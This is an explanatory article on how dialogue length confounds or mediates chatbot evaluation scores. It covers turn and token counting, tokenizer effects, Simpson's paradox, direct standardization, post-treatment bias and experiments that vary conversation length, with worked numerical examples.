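# Dialogue length as a confounder in evaluating chatbots

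## What dialogue length is and how it enters an evaluation

A chatbot is a program that holds a written conversation with a person. Nearly all current ones run on a large language model (LLM), a system trained to continue text. Developers, customers and researchers compare chatbots by scoring test conversations. One conversation may be a single question and answer, and another may be forty messages about the same broken code. The same chatbot often scores differently on the two. If chatbot A happens to have more long conversations than chatbot B, part of the gap between their scores may come from length rather than quality. Evaluators therefore often sort conversations by length before comparing scores. Whether this helps depends on what made the conversations long and what the evaluators counted to measure length.

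### How evaluators score a chatbot

An evaluation needs a set of dialogues, a judge, and a rule for turning judgments into a number. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tests how chatbots respond to users in a suicidal crisis, using 718 dialogues. Clinicians wrote the users' messages and finalized a weighted list of requirements for a good reply in each dialogue. The chatbot under test writes every reply, and three LLM judges (language models that score other models' output) then decide by majority whether its last reply meets each requirement. A dialogue's score is the share of the total weight that this last reply earns, and the chatbot's score is the mean over all dialogues. The best of 25 models scored 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%.

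People can do the judging instead. One of the collections in *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025) contains 1,920 dialogues, averaging six turns, that human evaluators rated from 1 to 5. The judge may also rate a dialogue as a whole. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that call outside software, has an LLM judge rate each dialogue on consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability. Efficiency makes up a fifth of the score and includes avoiding unnecessary turns, so a needlessly long dialogue loses points by design, and that part of the score should not be corrected for length.

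The other common format is the head-to-head comparison, in which two chatbots answer the same request and the judge picks the better answer. A chatbot's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) uses a benchmark of 805 instructions, and a GPT-4 judge compares the tested model's reply to each with that of a fixed baseline model. On Compar:IA, a French government comparison site analysed in *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), the public judges. A user writes to two anonymous models at once, can continue for several turns, and votes, so the user also decides how long the dialogue gets before the vote.

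### Four quantities called length

Dialogue length is the size of a whole conversation, measured in turns or tokens. A turn is one message by one speaker, except where noted below, and tokens are the word pieces that a model reads and writes. Reply length is the number of tokens or words in a single chatbot message. The part of the dialogue that the judge sees or scores can be much smaller than the whole. Rein and colleagues show their judges the entire conversation but have them score only the last reply. If an item had counted as met whenever any reply in the dialogue met it, the judges would have marked a further 13.5% of the items as met.

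Two invented dialogues show how far these measures can disagree. In both, the user opens and the chatbot has the last word.

| | Dialogue A | Dialogue B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 4 | 12 |
| Tokens per message | 300 | 100 |
| Total tokens | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Pairs of user message and reply | 2 | 6 |
| Replies that a further user message follows | 1 | 5 |
| Tokens in the last reply | 300 | 100 |

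Both dialogues fall in a band of 1,000 to 1,500 tokens, but only A falls in a band of one to five turns. A judge who scores the last reply has three times as much text to assess in A as in B.

Published studies use several of these rows under the one name "turn". Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtTrace*, a collection of chats whose participants also noted down their thoughts, count every message. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, a collection of chats that users had shared publicly, count a user message and its reply as one turn. WildChat, a large public set of ChatGPT conversations, therefore has a median length of 2 in the former and 1 in the latter. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, join each answer to the user message that comes after it. A chat of one question and one answer then contains no unit at all and drops out, and the averages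 climb: 3.3 for WildChat, where Yan and colleagues have 1.61, and 6.9 for ShareChat, where they have 4.62. (Biswas and Lin also kept only English chats, so the unit need not explain the whole difference.)

*Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025), a test of memory over very long chats, counts turns in a more unusual way. Its million-token chats average 1,067 user messages and as many replies, but 842 turns. Subtracting the 105 user messages that answer a question from the chatbot and the 120 follow-up questions leaves exactly 842, so a turn there seems to be a new request together with the follow-up questions and clarifications that belong to it. "Length" is also ambiguous. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a voting study, it means the total number of tokens in the chatbot's answers across all turns, which is neither the length of the dialogue nor that of a single reply.

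The number of tokens per turn varies between speakers, so turns can't be converted into tokens at a fixed rate. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found that users simulated by an LLM took fewer turns than human users and put more into each. In *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a study of customer-service chatbots, simulated users also wrote longer messages than real customers, with a median of 111 words against 19. But they took more turns as well, and a quarter of their conversations reached a cap of eight user messages.

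Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, which differs between model families. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) put the same English news texts through seven tokenizers and got 84,000 tokens with the one for Anthropic's fifth generation of Claude models and 52,000 to 54,000 with the others. At that ratio, an English dialogue of 400 tokens by most counts has about 630 by Claude's, so the same text falls outside a band of 0 to 500 tokens. Counts can also differ between versions of one model. Anthropic says the same input can take up to 1.35 times as many tokens with Claude Opus 4.7 as with Opus 4.6. Language matters even more. French needs 31% to 58% more tokens than English in Serval's measurements, and *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) reports that Hindi needs 4.78 times as many as English with GPT-4's tokenizer and 2.81 times as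 many with DeepSeek-V3's.

If an evaluator counts each chatbot's dialogues with that chatbot's own tokenizer, the same length band will therefore cover different amounts of text for different chatbots. Using one tokenizer for all dialogues removes this difference. Yan and colleagues used Llama 2's tokenizer and Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o's, so token counts from the two collections are only roughly comparable. A common tokenizer does not remove the gap in token counts between languages. *The African Language Tax* (2026) records words, characters and bytes as well as tokens, counting each the same way in all languages. For a multilingual test set, separate bands for each language are probably safer still.

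### Length bands and typical lengths

A length band, or bin, is a range of lengths into which evaluators sort dialogues or replies. The simplest use of bands is to report results separately for each one. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) splits clinical case descriptions into shorter and longer ones and finds far more inaccurate and harmful answers on the longer ones, which a single average would have hidden. Evaluators can also use bands to build a test set. *Beyond a Million Tokens* has chats of four lengths, from 128,000 tokens to 10 million. In *RefGPT*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) drew the number of turns and the word count of each message from distributions they chose before having GPT-4 write the dialogue.

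The most important use of dialogue length in comparing chatbots is to match answers from similar points in a conversation. To do this in their study of when users question a chatbot's answer, Biswas and Lin entered the position of each exchange into their regression in bands of 1, 2, 3, 4–5, 6–10, and 11 or more. Widening bands suit chat data because long conversations are scarce.

How scarce long conversations are depends on the source. Jin and colleagues found that over 60% of conversations in WildChat and 67% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million chats from a public demonstration site, have only two messages. Nearly 60% of WildChat conversations and over 90% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M are under 1,000 tokens. Conversations in newer collections are longer. ShareChat, which runs to October 2025, has a median of two exchanges (four messages), and its replies average 1,115 tokens, compared with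 520 in WildChat. Its platforms range from a mean of 5.28 exchanges on ChatGPT to 1.41 on Perplexity, a search-based service. ThoughtTrace has a median of eight messages. The real customers in *Screen Before You Serve* sent a median of three messages, and 24.3% sent only one. None of these is a sample of ordinary use. People chose which ShareChat conversations to make public, and Jin and colleagues recruited their participants and gave them ten minutes per task.

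Dialogue length in a test set depends on how the test is built. Only 38 of the 200 conversations in *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, exceed six turns, because each extra turn meant more work for the participants who annotated it. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) treats 6 turns as low, 16 as average and 21 as above average. Even the low figure is much longer than a typical WildChat conversation, which has two messages.

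In Jin and colleagues' data, the median user message has 13 tokens and the median reply has 561. A single ordinary exchange is too long for a band of 0 to 500 tokens, and the chatbot has written nearly all of it. Grouping such dialogues by tokens therefore sorts them largely by how wordy the chatbot is. Grouping by turns depends more on the user, who decides whether to write again, though the chatbot's last reply has some influence on that decision.

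### Confounder and mediator

Statisticians describe confounding in terms of an exposure, here the choice of chatbot, and an outcome, here the score. *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) gives the traditional definition of a confounder as a variable that precedes the exposure, is associated with it, and is also associated with the outcome among cases with the same exposure. VanderWeele and Shpitser consider this definition too loose, because controlling for some variables that meet it creates bias where there was none.

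Their own definition of a confounder is based on the conditions for a fair comparison. Let *Y*<sub>*a*</sub> be the score that a dialogue would get if chatbot *a* handled it. The comparison is unconfounded given a set of prior facts if, among dialogues that share those facts, *Y*<sub>*a*</sub> is independent of which chatbot actually handled them. A confounder is a member of some set that meets this condition but would no longer meet it if anything were left out.

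Suppose a shop sends refund disputes to chatbot A and questions about opening hours to chatbot B. Disputes take longer and leave customers less happy, whichever chatbot handles them. The type of request is a confounder here because it existed before either chatbot replied, determined which chatbot got the dialogue, and affects the score. The length of the finished dialogue only correlates with the type of request. Length can be a confounder in the strict sense only when it is fixed before the chatbot replies, as with the length of the customer's opening message or of a scripted history that evaluators place before the question.

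A mediator is a variable that the exposure changes and that in turn changes the outcome. Dubois and colleagues treat reply length as a mediator between the chatbot and its score, although their abstract also uses "confounders" loosely for such variables. A GPT-4 model's win rate against its own ordinary replies was 22.9% when they told it to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible. Some of the added detail may have been useful, so length alone may not explain the whole increase.

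The number of turns can also be a mediator. One participant in ThoughtTrace asked what to do in Paris, got an itinerary of roughly 1,500 words, found it overwhelming, and then asked for the top three things. A better first reply might have made the second request unnecessary, so the extra turns are a result of the chatbot's quality. But a long conversation may just as well come from a satisfied user with more to ask, since 57.0% of user messages in the same collection extended or deepened an earlier task and only 2.9% retried or revised one.

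### Three routes from length to score

Longer dialogues may score differently because the task is harder. In the clinical cases in *Preferred, Not Safer*, for example, the length of the description is probably a rough proxy for the complexity of the case.

The chatbot may also perform differently late in a dialogue, when it works from a long history that includes its own earlier replies. *TurnWise* (2026) tries to isolate this effect by comparing a model's reply in a multi-turn conversation with the same model's reply to a corresponding single request. If the multi-turn replies win less than half the time, the model does worse with the history than without it. To the extent that the two requests are equivalent, task difficulty cannot explain the gap.

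The judge may also react to length itself. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tests LLM judges on medical answers, answers twice as long ranked 1.66 places higher in two-turn conversations and 3.00 places higher in six-turn ones. Longer answers may also be better, so these figures do not isolate the judge's reaction to length. The direction of that reaction can depend on whether length is measured over the whole interview or per utterance. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), two LLM judges told to disregard length still ranked longer interviews slightly lower and interviews with longer individual utterances higher.

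A scoring rule can favor longer replies even if the judge does not. On DistressBench, longer replies to the same task tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.43), and each added sentence is another chance to satisfy an item on the scoring checklist. A simple adjustment for length moves the top model to seventh place. Rein and colleagues warn that this adjustment may be too harsh, because naming a crisis line or building a safety plan also makes a reply longer.

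Their results also show that the routes are hard to separate afterwards. Multi-turn dialogues scored 68.5% on average and single-turn ones 74.2%. The multi-turn tasks may be harder, their lists may be more demanding, and the scored reply comes after the model has built up its own context. Rein and colleagues tried to measure the decline directly by having clinicians label every turn. The clinicians' agreement was about 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.64 for their labels on the final replies of the same conversations, and the team withdrew the measure.

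## When length bands correct a comparison and when they mislead

### Length set by the task

Suppose that the shop with the refund disputes counts a dialogue as a success if the chatbot solves the customer's problem. Disputes always take more than 1,000 tokens and questions about opening hours always take fewer, whichever chatbot handles them. The shop sends most of the disputes to chatbot A and most of the simple questions to chatbot B, with these results:

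| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Short dialogues | 18 of 20 (90%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| Long dialogues | 48 of 80 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| All dialogues | 66 of 100 (66%) | 78 of 100 (78%) |

A scores higher than B on both short and long dialogues but 12 points lower overall. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. It happens here because the overall score weights each length band by its share of the dialogues, and B had more short dialogues, which were easier for both chatbots. Only a fifth of A's dialogues were short, so its overall score is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66%. Four-fifths of B's were short, so its overall score is 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 50 = 78%.

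Death rates raise the same problem. *Age adjusted death rates* (1995), a note on US health statistics, compares two invented communities of similar size. Community B has the higher death rate at every age but the lower rate overall, because 60% of community A's residents are 65 or older and only 10% of community B's are. The remedy, direct standardization, dates from the 19th century. Statisticians keep each community's own rate at each age but apply the rates of both to a single age distribution. For chatbots and length bands, the formula is

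*S*<sub>*a*</sub> = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w*<sub>*k*</sub> *Ȳ*<sub>*a*,*k*</sub>, with Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w*<sub>*k*</sub> = 1,

where *Ȳ*<sub>*a*,*k*</sub> is the mean score of chatbot *a* in band *k* and *w*<sub>*k*</sub> is the weight of that band, which is the same for every chatbot. An ordinary mean has the same form, except that each chatbot's own mix of dialogues supplies the weights.

Cattaneo and Farrell (2011), in *Efficient Estimation of the Dose–Response Function Under Ignorability*, set each weight to the band's share of all cases across groups. Half of the shop's 200 dialogues are short, so both weights are 0.5, and A scores 75% and B scores 67.5%. A's 12-point deficit therefore combines a 7.5-point lead from better performance with a 19.5-point loss from its harder mix.

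Other weights are just as legitimate if they match the traffic the evaluator cares about. For a shop where nine requests in ten are simple, the scores would be 87% and 81.5%. A is ahead in both bands, so it leads by 5 to 10 points whatever the weights. If each chatbot had won one band, the weights could have decided the winner. It is safer to choose the weights before seeing any scores and to publish the band scores as well.

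The formula's result is only as reliable as the band scores, and *Age adjusted death rates* lists their validity as an assumption. With only 20 dialogues in two of the four cells, the standard error of A's 7.5-point lead is about 7 points. Both chatbots also need some dialogues in every band, which the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) calls positivity. If B had never handled a dispute, weighting could not replace the missing score.

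The dialogues within a band must also be alike in everything else that affects success. If the shop had sent A the angrier customers among the disputes, A's 60% would understate its quality, and length bands would not correct for that. Rubin and Rosenbaum (2012) point out in *Reducing Bias in Observational Studies Using Subclassification on the Propensity Score* that grouping controls only for imbalances in what the evaluator has observed. They cite a 1968 analysis in which the statistician William Cochran compared death rates among cigarette smokers, pipe and cigar smokers, and nonsmokers within age groups. Age works well for grouping here because smoking cannot change it.

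### Length produced by the chatbot

A chatbot can affect the length of its dialogues. Suppose both chatbots now get the same 100 tasks and users rate each dialogue from 1 to 5.

| Task | Number | A's rating | A's tokens | B's rating | B's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 5 | 300 | 5 | 300 |
| Hard | 25 | 4 | 900 | 3 | 1,400 |
| Very hard | 25 | 2 | 2,000 | 1.5 | 2,500 |

A is never worse than B on any kind of task, and it leads by 4.00 to 3.63 on average. Since the tasks are the same, this plain average is already a fair comparison. An evaluator who nevertheless sorts the dialogues at 1,000 tokens gets the opposite result:

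| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Short band | 4.67 (50 easy, 25 hard) | 5.00 (50 easy) |
| Long band | 2.00 (25 very hard) | 2.25 (25 hard, 25 very hard) |
| All dialogues | 4.00 | 3.63 |

B leads in both bands, so direct standardization doesn't help. Weighting the bands by their share of all 200 dialogues gives B 3.97 and A 3.67, and any other weights would also put B ahead.

As with the shop, one chatbot is ahead in every band and the other is ahead overall, but this time the overall score gives the right comparison instead of the bands. An evaluator can't distinguish the two cases by the scores alone and has to know what made the dialogues long. *Adjustments and their Consequences* (Greenland and Pearl, 2010) therefore uses causal graphs, diagrams of what affects what, in its rules for when adjusting for a third variable changes the relation between two others.

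B comes out ahead because it is slow. If B had finished the hard tasks within 1,000 tokens and earned the same ratings, its averages would have been 4.33 in the short band and 1.50 in the long band, behind A in both. Because B ran long, 25 dialogues rated 3 fell in the long band, where they were above average, instead of the short band, where they would have been below average. This raised both averages without changing any rating. The effect is called the Will Rogers phenomenon, after a joke credited to the American comedian that the migrants who left Oklahoma for California during the Dust Bowl raised the average intelligence of both states.

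The effect can occur even between chatbots of equal quality. If a copy of A got the same ratings but used 500 more tokens on each hard task, both would average 4.00 overall. But the copy would average 5.00 in the short band and 3.00 in the long one, compared with 4.67 and 2.00 for the original. Ranking chatbots by their band scores would therefore reward a developer for letting middling dialogues run longer.

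Epidemiologists found a case of this in birth records. Babies of mothers who smoke are more likely to have a low birth weight, and babies with a low birth weight are more likely to die. Yet among low-weight babies, those of smokers die less often than those of nonsmokers, which makes smoking look protective. A common explanation is that smoking pushes some otherwise healthy babies below the weight cutoff, while low-weight babies of nonsmokers more often have a more dangerous condition.

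### Conditioning on a consequence of treatment

In both cases, the analyst conditions on a consequence of the treatment, that is, selects, sorts or adjusts cases by something that the treatment has changed. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, derive the resulting bias. Their formula carries over to chatbots if each task has an unrecorded difficulty *u* and A's true advantage *τ* is the same on every task. The difference between the chatbots' mean scores in band *k* is then

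*τ* + *γ* (E[*u* | A, *k*] − E[*u* | B, *k*]),

where *γ* is the change in score for each unit of difficulty (a negative number) and the expressions in E are the mean difficulty of A's and of B's dialogues in that band. If the evaluator assigns tasks at random, the mean difficulty over all dialogues is the same for both chatbots on average, and the bracket is zero. Within a band it usually isn't. A's long dialogues are the tasks that took long even with A, so they are harder than B's long dialogues, and the comparison is biased against A. In the 100-task example, A would have averaged 3.00 on the mix of tasks in B's long band, 0.75 ahead of B instead of 0.25 behind.

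In that example, the ratings depend only on the task and the chatbot, not on length. Montgomery and colleagues show that adjusting for a variable that has no effect on the score still causes bias if the variable and the score share an unmeasured cause, which here is difficulty. The bias can go in either direction, and a larger sample does not reduce it.

Montgomery and colleagues also demonstrated the problem in an experiment with 1,234 people recruited online. Everyone read a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on Colorado's supreme court. A randomly chosen group read a version that added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. This lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.214 on a four-point scale. After the biography, participants were asked how close Eid's politics were to their own, and the researchers split them by their answers. The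 endorsement then seemed to raise support by 0.257 among those who placed her close to themselves and to lower it by 0.460 among the others.

The effect reversed because the endorsement made Eid look more conservative. The people who felt close to her after reading about it were therefore more conservative themselves, averaging 4.63 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.65 for those who felt close to her without reading about it. The treatment had moved them across a boundary, as happened with B's hard tasks. Controlling for perceived distance in a regression, rather than splitting the sample, shrank the effect to −0.057, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Such a control combines the biases of the separate groups, so the same problem can affect any regression that corrects scores for length.

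Even researchers who run experiments often make this mistake. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental articles from three leading political science journals and found that 46.7% conditioned on a variable the treatment could have affected.

Their advice is for randomized experiments. When users choose their own chatbot, leaving length out can also be wrong. If people take their hardest problems to chatbot A, the unadjusted average underrates A, and dialogue length may be the only evidence of how hard the problems were. Rosenbaum (1984), in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*, shows that estimates with and without adjustment for a variable measured after treatment can both be biased, for different reasons. He writes that adjusting may be advisable if the variable is a plausible substitute for something relevant that nobody measured before the treatment, such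 as when test scores from the second year of high school replace scores from before high school. It may also be advisable if the groups differ a lot on a variable that the treatment should hardly have affected.

Dialogue length is a weaker stand-in than a test score if one chatbot routinely writes twice as much as another on the same problem. Rosenbaum says that analysts who adjust in this way will usually need to check their conclusions against a range of assumptions about how strongly the treatment affects the variable they adjust for. In the 100-task example, such a check shows that A still leads in both bands if B runs past 1,000 tokens on 12 or fewer of its 25 hard tasks, and that B leads in both if it does so on 16 or more. An evaluator with real logs would need outside evidence about how many hard tasks B runs past 1,000 tokens on, for instance from giving both chatbots a sample of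 the same tasks.

### Wide bands and arbitrary cut points

Bands can also fail when the chatbot has no influence on length. Suppose evaluators band requests by the length of the customer's opening message. Two equally good chatbots, A and B, succeed 95% of the time on the shortest messages and 5 points less often for every additional 100 tokens. In a band of 0 to 500 tokens, A's messages average 100 tokens and B's average 400, so A succeeds on 90% of its requests and B on 75%. The whole 15-point gap comes from length. When the relation is linear, as it is here, the gap due to length within a band is the slope times the difference between the chatbots' mean message lengths in that band.

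Evaluators can reduce the length bias that remains within bands by using narrower ones. The usual rule of thumb is five bands, which Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) trace to Cochran's 1968 observation that five groups remove at least 90% of the bias "for many continuous distributions". If the score changes linearly with length, length is normally distributed, and the two chatbots' length distributions differ by a small shift, then bands with equal numbers of dialogues remove a share of the bias equal to the share of the variance in length that lies between bands. This is 64% for two bands, 79% for three, 90% for five and 96% for ten.

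The 90% figure covers only bias from the variable that defines the bands, and it assumes that each band has the same number of cases. It also depends on the shape of the distribution. Lengths in chat data are far from normally distributed, since most dialogues are short and a few are very long. An exponential distribution, in which each further 100 tokens makes a case rarer by the same factor, is probably closer. If lengths are exponential and the chatbots' mean lengths differ slightly, five equal-sized bands remove only 79% of the bias. About 94% of the remaining bias is in the top band, because that band has no upper limit. An evaluator who can add one more band should therefore split the top one.

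Using five bands is more a convention than a finding, according to *Determination of the Optimal Number of Strata for Bias Reduction* (Akers, 2010). In simulated samples of 100 to 50,000 cases with 3 to 20 bands, more bands removed more bias, especially in large samples. Chance error shrinks as the sample grows but the bias inside a band does not, so five bands may be adequate for 200 dialogues but too few for 50,000. However, Cattaneo and Farrell show that narrower bands make the estimate more variable, and a very narrow band may contain no dialogues from one of the chatbots. Their theory allows bands of different widths, for example half as wide where data are plentiful.

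The number of groups also multiplies when evaluators match on more than length. Ten yes-or-no facts about each request give 1,024 possible groups, and most would be empty or contain only one chatbot. Rosenbaum and Rubin's solution is to group cases by their propensity score, the probability of getting one treatment rather than the other given everything known beforehand. They tried it on 1,515 heart patients who had received either bypass surgery or drugs. In the fifth of patients with the highest scores, 234 of 303 had received surgery, compared with 26 in the lowest fifth. Within these five groups, the surgical and drug patients were much more alike on 74 measurements. The median *F* statistic, which is larger the more the two kinds of patient differ, fell from 10.9 to 0.2. For chatbots, the corresponding score would be the probability that a request went to A, given its topic, language,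 opening length and so on. Finished dialogue length could not be included, because all 74 of the medical measurements came from before the treatment and finished length is known only after a chatbot has responded.

Where to put the boundaries is another choice, and it can change the winner. These are the same 200 dialogues from the 100-task example with the boundary in four different places:

| Boundary | Short band: A, B | Long band: A, B | Who leads |
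|---|---|---|---|
| 600 tokens | 5.00, 5.00 | 3.00, 2.25 | Tie in the short band, A in the long |
| 1,000 tokens | 4.67, 5.00 | 2.00, 2.25 | B in both |
| 1,500 tokens | 4.67, 4.33 | 2.00, 1.50 | A in both |
| 2,200 tokens | 4.00, 4.33 | none, 1.50 | B in the only band they share |

An evaluator who picks the boundary after seeing the scores can make either chatbot win. *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* recommends repeating an analysis with different numbers of groups, and repeating it with different boundaries would have exposed the problem here. But if the chatbot affected dialogue length, every boundary groups the dialogues by a variable the chatbot influenced, so several analyses can agree and still be wrong.

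### Stopping rules and departing users

In some evaluations, dialogue length is almost the same as the outcome. Suppose a test ends each dialogue as soon as the chatbot solves the task, or after five exchanges (each a user message and a reply) if it hasn't. Chatbot A has a 50% chance of solving the task in each exchange, and chatbot B has a 20% chance.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dialogues that end before the fifth exchange | 93.8% | 59.0% |
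| Success rate in those dialogues | 100% | 100% |
| Success rate in dialogues that reach the fifth exchange | 50% | 20% |
| Overall success rate | 96.9% | 67.2% |

Both chatbots succeed in 100% of short dialogues because only success can end a dialogue early. A's advantage comes almost entirely from having more short dialogues. Direct standardization removes that difference by weighting each band by its share of all dialogues, which shrinks the gap from 30 points to 7.

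When a test ends at the chatbot's first mistake, the long dialogues are the successful ones. A cap on length hides how much longer a dialogue might have continued, whether for one more message or for twenty. The simulated conversations that reached the cap in *Screen Before You Serve* may include both kinds.

Real users decide for themselves when to stop. A user can leave because the problem is solved or because the chatbot is useless, and the log may look the same either way. A study of election officials poses a similar problem. Researchers emailed officials a question about voter identification laws, signing some messages with Latino names and others with non-Latino white names. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails with Latino names and 70.5% of the others. The researchers also compared how friendly the answers were. Coppock (2019) objects that the name affects whether an official answers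 at all. The officials who answer emails with Latino names may be a friendlier group to begin with, so comparing only the answers could hide discrimination.

The same thing happens when evaluators look only at longer conversations. Suppose each chatbot gets 100 users, of whom 60 have a simple problem and give either chatbot a 5. The other 40 have an awkward problem. With A, all 40 stay for at least three exchanges and give it a 3, so A averages 4.2. With B, all 40 leave after one exchange, so B averages 5.0 among conversations of three exchanges or more.

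If users give ratings only at the end, the 40 who left B never rated it, and B's overall average is 5.0 as well. Dropping the bands therefore doesn't fix the comparison as it did for the 100 tasks. The evaluator has to count every conversation that began and make an assumption about the missing ratings. If the 40 users would each have given B a 1, its average is 3.4. B would score higher than A only if they would have rated it above 3 on average, which seems unlikely for people who left after one reply.

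Comparing replies at the same point in a conversation, with position bands like those of Biswas and Lin, does not solve this either. If dissatisfied users have left one chatbot by the sixth exchange but stayed with another, the sixth replies go to different kinds of users.

### Was length fixed before the chatbot acted?

Before sorting dialogues into length bands, an evaluator should check whether the length was fixed before the chatbot acted. That depends on which measure of length the evaluator uses.

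| Length used for the bands | Fixed before the chatbot acted? |
|---|---|
| The user's opening message | Yes |
| A scripted history, written before the test and the same for every chatbot | Yes |
| The point that a live conversation has reached | No, because earlier replies influence who is still there |
| A single reply | No |
| The finished dialogue, in turns or tokens | No, unless the task alone determines it |

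The exception in the last row applies to the shop, where disputes ran long and simple questions stayed short with either chatbot. Even there, grouping the dialogues by type of request would have been better than grouping them by final length.

Length bands are a reasonable correction if the chatbots don't influence how long their dialogues run, both chatbots appear in every band, the bands are narrow enough, and nothing else that matters differs within them. If the chatbots do influence length, it is usually better to compare their plain averages over the same tasks, or over tasks assigned at random, with every dialogue included. Band scores can still help describe where a chatbot's long dialogues go wrong, but they shouldn't be used to decide which chatbot is better.

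If the tasks differed, the evaluator needs a measure of their difficulty taken before the first reply. Users can be asked for one, but the question may change what they do next. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyze this trade-off in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. Measuring something before the treatment avoids post-treatment bias but can cause priming bias by influencing how people respond to the treatment.

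Evaluators can also keep length in the analysis by changing how they group tasks. *Stratification-based Instrumental Variable Analysis Framework for Nonlinear Effect Analysis*, a paper on medical statistics, proposes grouping cases by the value a variable would have had at one reference setting, instead of the value it actually had. For chatbots, this could mean running every task through one reference chatbot and sorting the tasks by the length of its dialogues, so that each task stays in the same band whichever chatbot is being tested. In the 100-task example with a boundary at 1,000 tokens, using A's lengths for both chatbots puts A ahead 4.67 to 4.33 in the short band and 2.00 to 1.50 in the long one. With B's lengths, they tie at 5.00 in the short band and A leads 3.00 to 2.25 in the long one.

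## Experiments that set the number of turns

When researchers set the number of turns, neither the chatbot nor the user decides which dialogues become long. This removes the main problem with length bands. But adding turns also adds words, which may give the model information or instructions, mislead it, or change the task. These experiments therefore measure the combined effect of the extra turns and their content.

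### More talk before the same question

In *Is Length Really A Liability?*, Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni kept the final question the same and varied what came before it. They took 999 yes/no questions from BoolQ, a common test of factual knowledge, and asked them at turn 1, 6, 11, 16 or 21, counting a user message and its reply as one turn. The model could answer yes, no or "I don't know".

The experiment uses four kinds of scripted conversation before the test question. In the first, the user only sets ground rules, such as asking the model to confirm that it won't guess. In the second, the user asks about related topics, for example biofuels before a question about the energy needed to make ethanol. The third uses invented terms in similar harmless questions, and the fourth uses them in requests that push the model toward the wrong answer. For instance, if the right answer is yes, the user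 in the fourth kind asks the model to promise not to say yes just to please.

Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-4-mini and DeepSeek-7B are small open models. When nothing came before the question, Qwen answered correctly 72% of the time and incorrectly 19% of the time. The figures were 61% and 38% for Phi, and 14% and 44% for DeepSeek. The rest of the answers were "I don't know", which DeepSeek gave 42% of the time and Phi 1%.

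For preceding talk of kind *s* and a conversation of length *L*, the regression has the form

ln(P(correct) / P(incorrect)) = *α* + *β*<sub>*s*</sub> + *γ*<sub>*s*</sub>*L*,

where *α* is the baseline for the question on its own, *β*<sub>*s*</sub> is the shift for that kind of talk, and *γ*<sub>*s*</sub> is the further change with each unit of length. A matching equation compares "I don't know" with incorrect answers. The estimates of *γ*<sub>*s*</sub> for correct answers are:

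| Preceding talk | Phi-4-mini | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground rules | 0.043 | 0.115 | 0.085 |
| Related topics | 0.011 | 0.028 | −0.004 (n.s.) |
| Invented terms | 0.022 | 0.023 | −0.002 (n.s.) |
| Misleading | 0.013 | 0.008 (n.s.) | −0.015 |

(n.s. = not distinguishable from zero)

Longer conversations improved the ratio of correct to incorrect answers in eight of the twelve cases and worsened it in one. Going from turn 6 to turn 21 multiplied Qwen2.5's ratio by about 3.6 after ground rules and by 0.8 after misleading talk. Longer misleading talk slightly improved Phi-4-mini's ratio, so whether length helps or hurts depends on both the content and the model.

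The measured effect of length can depend on how a benchmark scores "I don't know." As misleading talk got longer, Qwen2.5 made more errors and abstained less, which Neergaard and colleagues consider the most dangerous pattern. Phi-4-mini abstained more as talk of all four kinds got longer, so its share of correct answers could have fallen even while its ratio of correct to incorrect answers rose. Length could then appear to hurt Phi-4-mini on a benchmark that counts "I don't know" as a failure but help it on one that counts only wrong answers.

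The ground rules are meant to test length alone because they are unrelated to the topic, but they also tell the model how to answer. The user has asked it to rely only on widely accepted facts by turn 6, to read the question carefully by turn 11, and to avoid hedging by turn 21. The longest misleading conversations also contain four rounds of pressure instead of one. Some of the apparent effect of length may therefore come from the extra instructions and pressure.

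*AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect a model's judgments, comes closer to testing neutral filler. It places 50 turns before a code-review question. The model's answers shifted when those turns contained an even mix of yes and no judgments on other items. The shift was smaller when the turns contained no judgments, and for GPT-4.1 Nano it was indistinguishable from zero. That comparison has only 21 items, so it could easily miss a small effect. A smaller open model's answers still shifted somewhat without earlier judgments, which suggests that a long history alone can affect some models.

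Repeated pressure also poses a measurement problem. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) tracks the share of initially correct medical answers that survive successive turns of wrong suggestions, which can never rise. If a model kept 95% of its remaining correct answers at each turn, only 77% would be left after five turns, even though the model was no more likely to abandon a correct answer on the fifth turn than on the first.

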